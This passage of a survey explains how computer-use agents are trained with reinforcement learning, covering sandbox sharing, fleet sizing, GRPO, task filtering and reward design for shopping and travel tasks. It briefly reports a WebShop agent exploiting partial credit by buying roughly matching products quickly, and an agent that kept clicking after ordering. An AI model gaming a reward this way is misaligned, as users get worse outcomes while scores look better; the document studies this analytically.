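where $m_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the memory of the program that coordinates them. Sharing therefore saves $(N-1)m_P - m_{\text{ctrl}}$. This is a large saving for a heavy web server used through a light browser, and a small one when most of the memory belongs to the attempt itself.

In a test with eight web environments, sharing cut the applications' memory use from about 15 to 3 gigabytes. The agents and their browsers used about 7 gigabytes either way, so total memory use fell by roughly half. Copy-on-write alone barely reduced the applications' memory use, but it cut disk use by more than half.

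Yan and colleagues' main results are up to 6.2 times the throughput (environments completed per second) and a 9.2-fold reduction in memory per environment, both measured with eight environments running at once. They ran the tests on OSWorld and two sets of tasks on self-hosted websites, WebArena and VisualWebArena. VisualWebArena requires agents to interpret images.

| Tasks | Gain in throughput | Memory per environment, separate | Memory per environment, shared |
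|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2.2 times | 2,103 MB | 464 MB |
| VisualWebArena, main text | 6.2 times | 1,745 MB | 190 MB |
| VisualWebArena, appendix | 4.3 times | 329 MB | 188 MB |
| OSWorld | 3.1 times | 2,654 MB | 837 MB |

Both headline figures come from VisualWebArena, for which the paper reports inconsistent results. An appendix table that is supposed to list the exact measurements behind the main result shows a 4.3-fold gain in throughput and a memory reduction of less than half. For the other two sets of tasks, the table matches the main result. For full desktops, a roughly threefold improvement in both throughput and memory use is the safer figure.

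The throughput gain on OSWorld grew to 5.1 times with 16 environments, but the paper reports no tests with hundreds. Sharing also gives up some of the protection that Qin and colleagues wanted, because a crash in a shared shop program stops every attempt using it, whereas a crash in a separate virtual machine affects only one. A large fleet would probably need many shared programs, each serving a modest number of attempts.

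### Capacity and actual use

The largest figures are for a fleet's capacity, and a training run may use much less. *Qwen-CUA* reports access to nearly 100,000 virtual processor cores on Alibaba's cloud, enough for tens of thousands of environments at once. Apple's team used 10 cores per desktop, and at that rate 100,000 cores would support only 10,000 desktops, so the Qwen figure is based on fewer cores per environment.

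In the main training run, up to 2,000 environments were active at once, with average utilization above 75 percent. The run took about five days and used 512 Nvidia H200 graphics processors, half to run the model during attempts and half to train it.

These numbers give a rough idea of how long an attempt lasted. *Little's law*, a result from the study of queues, relates three averages in any steady process:

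$$L = \lambda W.$$

$L$ is the number of attempts in progress, $\lambda$ is the rate at which they finish, and $W$ is the time each one takes. Each of the run's 1,000 updates used 128 tasks with up to 20 attempts per task, or about 2.56 million attempts in all. Five days is 7,200 minutes, so about 356 attempts finished per minute. With all 2,000 environments busy, each attempt would have lasted $2{,}000 / 356 \approx 5.6$ minutes. With 75 percent (1,500) busy, each would have lasted about 4.2 minutes.

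So an attempt probably occupied a computer for roughly four to six minutes, including the reset and scoring. This is an estimate, not a figure the team reported. If the run often started fewer than 20 attempts per task, each one lasted longer, up to about seven minutes. The estimate fits the five-minute average in *CUA-Universe*.

The law also implies that faster software would reduce the number of computers needed. Suppose an attempt has 50 actions and each includes two seconds of unnecessary waiting, like the fixed pauses that *cua-speedrun* found. Removing those pauses would shorten every attempt by 100 seconds. Running the same 356 attempts per minute would then take about 590 fewer computers, provided the servers running the model could keep up.

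A larger fleet would not have sped up this run proportionally. Each update used at most 2,560 attempts, so 20,000 environments would have held nearly eight updates' worth at once. Many of those attempts would have come from an outdated model by the time they finished. Spare computers are still useful for other work, such as screening tasks before training. The team tried each candidate task eight times, which for all of its roughly 40,000 tasks would take 320,000 attempts. At five minutes each, those attempts would occupy 2,000 computers for about 13 hours.

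The best-known speed figure for a smaller fleet comes from Qin and colleagues, who report that 1,024 desktops completed about 1,420 attempts per minute. This is four times the rate estimated for the Qwen run, which used twice as many machines. By Little's law, each attempt lasted about 43 seconds. The figure needs some care because the attempts were short, averaging 15 steps, and were made to collect demonstrations.

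The desktops barely slowed one another down. Qin and colleagues put the time for running the same 2,863 attempts one at a time at 115,654 seconds, or about 40 seconds each. But the parallel collection lasted only 121 seconds, excluding set-up, and each desktop completed fewer than three attempts on average. That is too short to show whether the rate would hold over five days, with crashes, restarts and slowing disks.

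The whole collection cost $43 in cloud rental. At 23 cents per desktop per day, 1,024 desktops cost about $10 an hour, so $43 would rent them for more than four hours. Most of the money presumably paid for set-up and other time outside the two minutes of work.

Running two thousand desktops for five days, on the scale of the Qwen run, would cost about $2,300 at the lowest rate that Qin and colleagues found and $21,000 at the highest. The run also used about 61,440 hours of graphics-processor time. At 35 cents an hour, that time would cost about as much as the desktops at their highest rate, and graphics processors normally rent for several times that. Leaving some desktops idle is therefore much cheaper than leaving the graphics processors idle until attempts finish.

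## Turning parallel attempts into learning

Once a fleet of computers has produced thousands of scored attempts, the training software uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next. Nearly all recent systems do this by comparing attempts at the same task.

The usual method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which came from work on mathematics problems. Older methods, such as proximal policy optimisation, train a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, and count the attempt as good if it beats the prediction. GRPO needs no second network because it runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average score. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing GRPO. Doing without the second network makes a considerable difference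 for a model like Qwen-CUA, which has 397 billion parameters.

### One update, step by step

*Qwen-CUA* describes its updates in enough detail to follow one from start to finish:

1. The system picks 128 tasks and starts up to 20 attempts at each, all from the task's saved starting state.
2. The model works on each attempt for up to 100 turns.
3. The system discards attempts that broke down and keeps the first 16 valid ones for each task.
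4. Each task's checker inspects the final state of the computer and returns a reward between 0 and 1.
5. The software compares each reward with the others in its group of 16.
6. It cuts long attempts into pieces that fit into the model's input.
7. It adjusts the weights in a single pass over the data and moves on to the next batch.

The comparison in step 5 produces a number called the *group-relative advantage*:

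$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}.$$

$r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

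Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets a normalized reward of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The four successes together have the same total weight as the twelve failures. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

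If all 16 attempts get the same score, whether they all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

When no attempt in a group finishes the task, partial credit can still provide a learning signal if some attempts got further than others. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference in scores. If four attempts score 0.5 and twelve score 0, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if the four had finished. If a checker awarded a few points for something irrelevant, the division would scale those up too.

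### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Groups with identical scores waste computer time, so developers try to avoid tasks that produce them. Before each reinforcement learning run, the Qwen team had the current model try every candidate task eight times and kept the tasks that it solved between one and seven times. If the model's chance of success on one attempt is $p$, a task passes this filter with probability

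$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The table compares this with the chance that a training group of 16 will contain both successes and failures.

| Chance of success per attempt | Passes the filter | Group of 16 has mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |

The filter works well at the extremes but makes many mistakes on hard tasks. It rejects two thirds of tasks with a 5 percent success rate, although more than half of the training groups for such tasks would have been useful. These are also the tasks where a success would teach the model most. More trials would reduce the error but would also take more computer time before training starts.

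A filter applied once also goes out of date, because the model improves during the run and difficult tasks become routine. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running estimate of the success rate for each task. After each round of attempts, the new estimate is 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the success rate in that round. If the model succeeds on all eight new attempts at a task estimated at 50 percent, the estimate rises to 60 percent.

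Their system then favours tasks whose estimated success rate $\hat{p}$ is close to one half, with the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{p}-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right).$$

A task with a 50 percent success rate has a weight of 1, and one at 10 or 90 percent has a weight of about 0.28. The 50 percent target fits the advantage formula, because a group of attempts has the largest total effect on the model when half of them succeed. A fifth of each batch comes from outside the favoured pool so that the system doesn't lose track of the other tasks. In an ablation test, removing only this sampling method lowered the agent's OSWorld score from 68.7 to 63.7 percent.

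*EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader mixture of tasks of suitable difficulty, replayed successes on difficult tasks, and a controlled number of impossible tasks. An agent needs some practice at recognising when it can't do what the user wants, but too many impossible tasks could presumably teach it to give up early.

Systems also differ in how they handle uniform groups that get past the filter. *Qwen-CUA* leaves them in the batch, where they add zeros. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* drops them and reuses earlier attempts to avoid collecting new ones at every step.

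### Which actions get the credit

The advantage is calculated for the whole attempt and applied to every action in it. If a group contained only the two Thunderbird attempts described earlier, their advantages would be +1 and −1. The successful attempt would make their five shared actions more likely and the failed one would make them less likely, so the effects would roughly cancel. The agent would therefore learn mainly, and correctly, from the difference between unticking one menu entry and switching off the whole header.

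The same averaging works in larger groups. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts open the right menu and 4 of those succeed, while all 8 attempts that don't open it fail. Opening the menu receives a total push of $4 \times 1.73 - 4 \times 0.58 \approx +4.6$, and the alternative receives −4.6. Opening the menu is therefore reinforced overall, even though half of the attempts that opened it failed.

This is a slow and noisy way to learn. Chen, Liu and colleagues object in *STEP* that it penalises correct actions in failed attempts. It also rewards pointless detours in successful ones. Averaging corrects these errors only if enough attempts pass through the same situation, but after 50 turns, 16 attempts may be on 16 different screens.

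Differences in length can also skew the update. Suppose the 4 successes take 10 steps each and the 12 failures take 30. If the software copies each attempt's advantage onto each of its steps and adds them up, the successes contribute $40 \times 1.73 \approx 69$ and the failures $360 \times 0.58 \approx 208$. The update then mostly discourages steps taken in failed attempts, even though many of those steps were harmless.

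The Qwen team avoids this by averaging over the tokens in each attempt, so that long and short attempts count equally. *EvoCUA-1.5* uses step-level policy optimisation, which is also designed to preserve the balance between attempts after splitting them into steps. Lai and colleagues pool the steps of all attempts and compute the mean and standard deviation over the pool. In the example, this gives each successful step +3.0 and each failed step −0.33, so the totals are +120 and −120. *OS-Helix* (2026) also adjusts for the number of steps, because its agent mixes mouse clicks with pieces of code that can each replace many clicks.

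### Cutting up long attempts

A long attempt contains too many screenshots for the model to process at once during training. The Qwen team therefore cuts each finished attempt into overlapping slices. To do this, it applies the same rule the agent uses to replace old screenshots with placeholders, moving the boundary forward by 10 turns each time. Each slice contains the task, the text of earlier reasoning and actions, and the recent screenshots.

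Every slice gets the full reward of the attempt. The update trains only on the reasoning and actions that the model wrote in the active part of the slice. The instruction, the screenshots and any messages from the user serve as context, because the model shouldn't learn to predict them. Slicing ensures that the late steps of a long attempt are used in training, but it doesn't identify which step was responsible for the result.

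Slice size affects training speed. A batch of 256 attempts with 50 turns each yields 12,800 training items if every turn is a separate item, and about 2,560 if each slice covers five turns. Lv and colleagues found that five-screenshot slices cut the time per update from 750 to 265 seconds, a 2.83-fold speed-up.

The number of screenshots the agent could see also affected how well it did. In one comparison, it solved 58.9 percent of OSWorld tasks with five screenshots, 56.4 percent with one and 56.8 percent with fifteen. The difference was far larger on the task of saving every open blog article as a PDF named after its title. With five screenshots, the agent succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts. With one, it saved the files but did not rename them, and it failed all 8. With eight or fifteen, it fell into loops and also failed all 8.

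Lv and colleagues attribute the loops to outdated screenshots that distract the model. Their agent has 9 billion parameters, while the much larger Qwen agent keeps up to 20 screenshots, so the best number of screenshots to keep probably depends on the model.

### Learning from slightly outdated attempts

Asynchronous training keeps the computers busy while the model learns, but some attempts come from an older version of the model than the one being updated. Such data is called *stale* or *off-policy*.

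Stale data can be misleading, because an action that was good for the old model may lead the new one into situations that it handles differently. *Qwen-CUA* therefore limits the gap between the two models to four optimiser steps (weight updates). Lai and colleagues limit the size of the store of finished attempts, so that old ones don't accumulate.

The update also has to account for whatever gap remains. For each token, the software computes the ratio between its probability under the current model and under the model that wrote it:

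$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token} \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{history})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the token's probability has not changed. If the probability has risen from 10 to 20 percent, the ratio is 2. The model has already moved a long way in that direction, so pushing it further based on old evidence is risky.

The common remedy is *clipping*. Lai and colleagues stop raising a token's probability once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Lv and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28, which gives the model more room to adopt actions it rarely tried before. Both groups also add a small penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy of the model.

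Clipping is abrupt, since a token just inside the limit has its full effect and one just outside has none. The Qwen team uses soft adaptive policy optimisation instead, which reduces the effect gradually. Compared with an unclipped update, each token has the weight

$$w = 4s(1-s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(\rho-1)}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The table shows the result for tokens with a positive advantage, where $\tau = 1$.

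| Ratio $\rho$ | Weight with clipping at 1.28 | Weight with the soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The soft gate is far more permissive at moderate distances. For negative advantages, the team sets $\tau$ to 1.05 so that the weight falls faster. Lowering one token's probability raises that of many others, which the team considers more destabilising than raising it. The team calls the distinction between positive and negative advantages important, but the two settings give almost the same weights (0.42 and 0.39 at a ratio of 3).

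Clipping and soft gating both use a single ratio to correct for old data and to limit the size of the update. In *A-3PO*, Li, Wu and Shen discuss a method that separates these two functions by measuring the size of the update against a more recent version of the model. This makes asynchronous training more stable, but it normally requires an extra pass through the model at every step. *A-3PO* replaces that pass with an approximation. The paper deals with language models generally, and the benefit for computer-use agents has not yet been measured.

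### Keeping the attempts different

GRPO depends on variety among the model's attempts, but it also tends to reduce that variety. Each update makes successful choices more likely, so the model gradually settles on one way of doing each task. Its 16 attempts become more alike and tend to succeed or fail together, so the advantages shrink towards zero.

Researchers measure variety by *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on one:

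$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid h).$$

If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one action has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and most groups of 16 attempts will contain few or no examples of the other three.

Lai and colleagues saw this happen after 180 updates, when their agent's success rate stopped rising and its entropy had fallen. They first tried a looser clipping limit, which slowed the loss of entropy but also slowed learning.

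Their solution, Entropulse, inserts a round of imitation. During reinforcement learning, the system saved all of its successful attempts, which most methods use once and discard. The researchers randomly selected successes for each task, about 130,000 steps in total, and trained the model to imitate them, so they didn't need to collect new attempts. The saved attempts came from many earlier versions of the model, which had solved the tasks in different ways, so imitating them restored some of the lost variety. Reinforcement learning then resumed until update 360.

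A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 42.0 percent of OSWorld tasks after the first round of reinforcement learning, 41.5 percent after the imitation round and 45.8 percent after the second reinforcement learning round. So the imitation round didn't directly improve the agent, but it made further improvement possible. Continuing training without the imitation round led to lower rewards.

Most of the late improvement came from workflows that involve several applications, where the success rate rose from 16.1 percent at the end of the first reinforcement learning round to 27.2 percent at the end of the second. Basic operating-system tasks stayed at 83.3 percent and office tasks at about 46 percent. This pattern fits the explanation, since long workflows allow more routes, and a model that settles on one too early misses more alternatives.

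### Rewards for individual steps

The main alternative to scoring whole attempts is to score the steps within them. A *process reward* comes from a model that grades each action, and a *milestone reward* is given for reaching a recognisable intermediate point, such as having the right flight in the basket. If the grades are accurate, they solve the credit problem directly, because a correct click in a failed attempt still earns a reward.

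*PRO-CUA* uses process rewards to get more training out of each visit to a slow environment. The current agent first works on tasks and records the screens it reaches. Training then happens outside the environment. For each recorded screen, the model proposes several pairs of reasoning and action, and a second model grades them. The group now consists of alternatives for a single step, so the environment doesn't have to run them all.

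In tests on three live-web benchmarks, training with a grading model did better than imitating only successful attempts or step-level training with fixed rules. Fixed rules need a known correct action or a successful attempt to compare with, while a grading model can also use failed attempts.

Other systems add smaller corrections to the final score. *HybridCUA* (2026), whose agent can use a command line as well as the screen, adds bonuses for using the command line well, weighted 0.1 for whole attempts and 0.3 for single steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), whose method is for agents in general, gives more credit to actions with a useful local effect and less to repeated actions that achieve nothing. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* adds a reward for using fewer steps but gives it only when the attempt succeeds, so an agent can't earn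 it by giving up quickly.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reports that one process reward model added 7.7 points on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and that a 2026 system with milestone rewards roughly doubled the success rate on hard tasks. These gains are as large as many of those from final scores alone, but they come from different agents and tests. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same number of attempts with each type of reward.

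The Qwen team decided against step rewards, arguing that a score for the computer's final state can't be used to judge any single action. The team does let checkers give partial credit for separate parts of the result, which provides some of the benefit of milestones without using a model to judge clicks. If a grading model misjudges a type of click, it will reinforce the wrong behavior every time that click comes up, so whether to use step rewards depends on how reliable the grades are.

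Step rewards also can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. Sahu and Pandey studied this on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Their agent sometimes placed the correct order and then kept clicking, which could lead to a second order. They trained it with a judge model that gave each step after completion a reward of 0. The agent shifted from the harmful click to scrolling and other clicks. In three training runs, it never chose to stop on the test screens.

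They then trained the agent to copy the judge's recommended action, which was to stop, and it stopped on every test screen. But stopping was correct on all of those screens, and an agent trained this way also tended to stop too early elsewhere. The failure of reward alone, however, follows from the method, because an update can only adjust the probability of actions the model took, and the agent had not chosen to stop in any of the 15 sampled cases.

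### What reinforcement learning added

Few papers report the agent's score immediately before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the results of three that do, in percentage points. To test their shared sandboxes, Yan and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

| Agent and test | Score before training | Gain from imitation | Gain from reinforcement learning |
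|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, OSWorld | 15.2 | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, OSWorld | 15.0 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Yan and colleagues, VisualWebArena | 18.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Yan and colleagues, WebArena | 8.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| *Qwen-CUA*, held-out tasks | not reported | not reported | 3.6 at its peak |

The 13.9-point gain is the outlier. It covers two rounds of reinforcement learning with the imitation round between them, and the agent could call programming interfaces as well as use the screen. The agent in Yan and colleagues' tests was even weaker after imitation and gained much less, so a low starting score doesn't explain the difference. Their study used a single machine with eight graphics processors, so less practice may partly explain the smaller gain.

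The Qwen run shows how much computation a strong agent can need to gain a few points. Its score on held-out tasks, which it didn't train on, was 0.734 before reinforcement learning and peaked at 0.770 after 800 of the 1,000 updates. It then slipped to 0.762 over the last day. Reaching the peak took about four days on 512 graphics processors, or about 14,000 processor-hours for each point gained. The team chose the best of 50 saved versions by this same score, so the peak slightly overstates the gain. The 2.8-point gain at the end of training is the more cautious figure.

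On the training tasks, the smoothed score rose from an early low of 0.49 to about 0.64, a much larger gain. The filter had selected tasks that the model solved only sometimes, so they had more room for improvement. Some of the difference may also come from skills that didn't carry over to other tasks.

Whether to trust a gain of 3 or 4 points depends on how much the result would vary if the developers repeated the training. Sahu and Pandey tested this on small repairs to a 35-billion-parameter agent. When they trained the same configuration twice, the agent clicked correctly on 5 percent of test screens after the first run and 86 percent after the second. Evaluating the same trained model again gave almost the same result. The variation came mostly from which data the agent happened to train on and from chance differences between runs. They calculate that with this much variation, a true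 gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss in at least a third of single comparisons.

That is probably too pessimistic for large runs, because their repairs used only a handful of examples, while a large run averages over many thousands of attempts. Yan and colleagues provide a modest check. They ran the whole training process twice, once on ordinary Docker sandboxes and once on their own, and collected demonstrations separately each time. Reinforcement learning added 3.1 and 3.0 points on WebArena, 3.2 and 3.0 on VisualWebArena, and 3.9 both times on OSWorld. These results agree closely, though two runs are not many. The margins of error in *SCALECUA* come from testing one trained model four times, so they leave out the kind of variation that Sahu and Pandey found most important.

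Larger reported gains usually come from more than reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 41.8 to 68.7 percent on OSWorld, but this gain came from their whole pipeline, including an initial stage of training on generated tasks. In their ablation, the base model scored 43.9 percent, so even the starting point varies by two points. Adding tasks made from the agent's earlier attempts, by splitting failed tasks into easier ones and combining solved tasks into harder ones, alone raised the score from 64.6 to 68.7 percent.

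*EvoCUA-1.5* reports 63.2 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. Its predecessor, *EvoCUA* (2026), learned mainly from previously collected attempts and reached 56.7 percent on OSWorld. *EvoCUA* had named online practice as the way to improve further, and the later score is consistent with that. But the training tasks and methods also changed, so the 6.5-point difference is at best a rough upper estimate of what online practice added.

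Demonstrations contributed more than reinforcement learning in most of the direct comparisons, with WebArena as the exception, and also in the NorthCUA agent described earlier. Their contribution to Qwen-CUA is harder to isolate because the team trained it in several cycles. The final agent scored 13 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than Qwen3.7, the team's earlier general model, while the last reinforcement learning run added under 4 points on its own test. The two tests differ, but most of the improvement probably came from sources other than that run, including new demonstrations.

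Reinforcement learning influenced which demonstrations the team collected. After each cycle, the team looked for tasks that the latest agent still failed and applications where it was weak. Stronger models then produced new demonstrations for the failed tasks, and human annotators supplied others. The team used the improved collection to train a fresh model from the same earlier checkpoint, rather than continuing to train the latest agent. It then ran reinforcement learning again.

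*CUA-Master* (2026) follows a similar plan. It starts each round of imitation from the same base model, trains on a growing set of checked attempts, and leaves reinforcement learning until last. Restarting prevents the side effects of repeated training from building up. It also meant discarding the weight changes from each earlier Qwen reinforcement learning run, so only what the team had learned about the agent's weaknesses carried over into the next model.

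## Why everyday errands are harder to define than games

The training procedure described so far starts from a reward that can already be calculated. The advantage formula is the same for a game of chess and a holiday booking, and it pushes the agent towards whatever the reward measures. Deciding what to measure is trivial for chess, but it is most of the problem when the task is booking a holiday.

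### What makes a game easy to score

The rules of chess determine whether any position is checkmate, a draw or still in play. Both players accept the same rules, so the result doesn't depend on who judges it. A program can apply the rules almost instantly without missing anything relevant, because nothing outside the board counts. A player who loses a queen by mistake but still wins gets the same point as one who played perfectly.

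The request "Find me a flight under $400" has none of these properties. It rules out some bookings but may leave hundreds, and two travellers who type the same words may want different flights.

Let $U_\theta(x)$ be how good booking $x$ is for a traveller with wishes $\theta$, and let $C(x, u)$ be the score a program calculates from the booking and the instruction $u$. If two travellers send the same $u$ but rank two bookings in opposite orders, $C$ can match at most one of their rankings, however carefully the program is written. To do better, the developer has to give the program more information about the traveller or narrow the task until the travellers' differences no longer matter.

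### A flight under $400

Suppose the search finds two flights. Flight A costs $310 and takes 14 hours. Flight B costs $395 and takes 7 hours. A check that the price is below $400 accepts both flights.

To compare them, let $v$ be the value that the traveller puts on an hour. The full cost of each flight is then

$$\text{A: } 310 + 14v, \qquad \text{B: } 395 + 7v.$$

The two are equal when $v = 85/7$, or about $12 an hour. A is better below that value and B is better above it. For a student who values an hour at $5, A costs $380 in total and B costs $430. For a consultant who values an hour at $30, A costs $730 and B costs $605. The wrong booking costs the student an extra $50 and the consultant an extra $125, and the price check reports a success either way.

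This check gives the agent no reason to prefer either flight, because both bookings score 1. A developer could break the tie with a small bonus for each dollar saved, but the agent would then learn to book A for everyone, including the consultant. A bonus for short journeys would teach it to book B for everyone. If 70 percent of travellers value an hour above $12, an agent that always books B suits 70 percent of them, and more training on the same sentence can't raise that share.

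Even a single value of $v$ per person is too simple, because the same traveller might accept a long layover on holiday but pay a lot to avoid one before a job interview.

### Five sources of difficulty

The task in the flight example is hard to score because *it has several criteria and the user hasn't said how to trade them off*. An errand can be hard to score for at least four other reasons.

*Missing details* are the simplest problem. If a suitcase costs $40 extra, flight B comes to $435, and the instruction doesn't say whether the limit includes luggage. Users also seldom say how firmly they mean the details they do give. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy and gets one through its competitor OpenTable. They assume that most users would accept this,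 because the goal was to get a table. Some users would not, perhaps because they have credit with Resy.

*Tacit limits* are things that the user would forbid but doesn't think to mention. For example, a user might ask an agent to answer a colleague's question about a client without saying that the client, who is copied in on the thread, must not see the answer. A reply to everyone on the thread could do serious damage even if it is accurate, polite and on time. Rosset and colleagues give a shopping example, in which an agent buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for. They point out that criteria written in advance can't cover every way a task might go wrong, so they search each finished attempt separately for unrequested changes.

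Even when an instruction is clear, the result is hard to check if the correct answer changes over time. One of their examples is a request for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic. The correct basket depends on the stock, so a check that accepts only organic blueberries will mark a correct purchase wrong once they sell out. Freezing the site's data, as the mock sites described earlier do, solves this, but the agent then gets no practice with changes such as a fare rising between search and payment unless someone builds them in.

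Finally, some errands depend on *quality that only the user can judge*, sometimes much later. A hotel can meet every stated requirement and turn out to be above a nightclub. A condolence email may seem fine to everyone except the sender, who knows the recipient. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which is about programming agents, argues that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. If so, asking users more questions at the start would help but wouldn't capture everything. The delay is also a problem, because the main Qwen-CUA training run lasted five days and a user may not be able to judge a summer holiday for months.

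### A score for shopping

Researchers have mostly dealt with these difficulties by narrowing the task. In an early and influential example, *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a mock shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon and collected 12,087 shopping instructions. To get the instructions, they showed paid workers a product and asked them to describe it for an automatic shopper without being too specific. Each request was therefore written to fit a known answer, whereas real shoppers start with a need and may not know which product would meet it.

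When the agent clicks Buy, a program calculates the reward:

$$r = k \times \frac{m_a + m_o + b}{n_a + n_o + 1}.$$

The instruction specifies $n_a$ attributes and $n_o$ options, and the product the agent bought matches $m_a$ of the attributes and $m_o$ of the options. The term $b$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $k$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Without it, an agent asked for butter could score well by buying plant-based meat, since both may come in packs of two and carry the labels "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO".

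One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, for less than $90. The hidden target has two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys grey shoes meeting the other three criteria gets $3/4 = 0.75$. If it buys shoes that meet every criterion except price, and pays $300, it also gets 0.75. Few shoppers would consider these purchases equally good, but the formula has to weight each criterion somehow, and equal weights are as arbitrary as any others.

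Any product that meets all the criteria gets a full reward of 1, even if it isn't the one the worker saw. In 2022, human experts met that standard on 59.6 percent of the test instructions, and the best agents did so on about 29 percent.

Reinforcement learning raised those agents' average score from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the share of full successes fell from 29.1 to 28.7 percent. That drop is about two of the 500 test instructions, so it could easily be chance. The agent's behaviour clearly changed, however. Its average attempt shrank from 9.4 to 4.8 steps, and it looked at fewer products. The scores for type, attributes and price rose, but the score for options such as size and colour fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Because purchases could earn partial credit, buying something roughly correct quickly was a good way to raise the average.

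Those results are now out of date. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents by having them practise the last steps of successful attempts first, then start from progressively earlier points. Their models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters succeed on 80.2 and 82.6 percent of WebShop tasks, well above the human experts of 2022, though the models and the experts may not have been tested on the same instructions.

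Large models without this training do far worse. Du and colleagues list 23.7 percent for GPT-4o and 35.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, and *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 17.2 percent for a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to understand shoppers better than one more than fifty times its size, so much of the gain probably comes from learning how this particular shop works and labels its products. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system for automatically improving the software around a model, attributes 17 percent of WebShop failures to colour matching, such as an agent treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible, although whether a wine-coloured dress counts as red is up to the buyer.

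Newer shopping tests represent the buyer more fully. *ShopSimulator* (2026) keeps WebShop's attribute matching but adds a simulated shopper the agent can question. This creates a new source of error because the simulated shopper sometimes adds wishes, distorts them or doesn't answer.

*PACEShop* (2026) comes closest to the flight example. It takes a recommendation that was good for one shopper and pairs it, unchanged, with a different shopper. The recommendation is now bad because it conflicts with the new shopper's budget, firm requirements, favourite brands or preferred features. A check based only on the product can't detect the difference.

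Many shopping failures, though, come from carelessness about facts that a program could check, rather than from the shopper's unstated wishes. *Shopping Companion* (2026) tests agents on tasks that depend on a shopper's preferences, and analyzes 69 failed attempts by GPT-5. In 27 of them, the agent asserted a feature such as "pet-safe" without confirming it on the product page, usually because the product's title suggested it. The agent made up a preference in only 7.

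### A score for travel plans

A travel plan has many more parts than a purchase. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, a different team from the one behind OSWorld, wrote 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent plans each trip from a frozen database of nearly four million records, and a program then checks the plan against two sets of rules:

| Kind of rule | What the program checks |
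|---|---|
| Stated in the request | total budget; room type; house rules on things like pets and smoking; cuisine; no flights or no driving |
| Common sense | every item exists in the database; nothing essential is missing; activities are in that day's city; the order of cities is reasonable; no repeated restaurants; no repeated attractions; no conflicting transport; stays meet each lodging's minimum |

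A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every applicable rule, which is much harder than satisfying most of them. If a plan had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of the eight common-sense rules, it would pass all eight only $0.9^8 \approx 43$ percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's plans passed 63.3 percent of the individual common-sense checks, but only 2.0 percent of the plans passed all eight, and 0.6 percent also met the stated requirements.

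The common-sense rules are an attempt to write down unstated expectations. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the rules reflect the team's own consensus. For example, the ban on repeating restaurants would be wrong for a family that goes back to the one place where their child will eat.

Once the rules exist, they can serve as a reward. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, add up five numbers:

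$$r = s_{\text{cs}}^{\text{micro}} + s_{\text{cs}}^{\text{macro}} + s_{\text{hard}}^{\text{micro}} + s_{\text{hard}}^{\text{macro}} + s^{\text{success}}.$$

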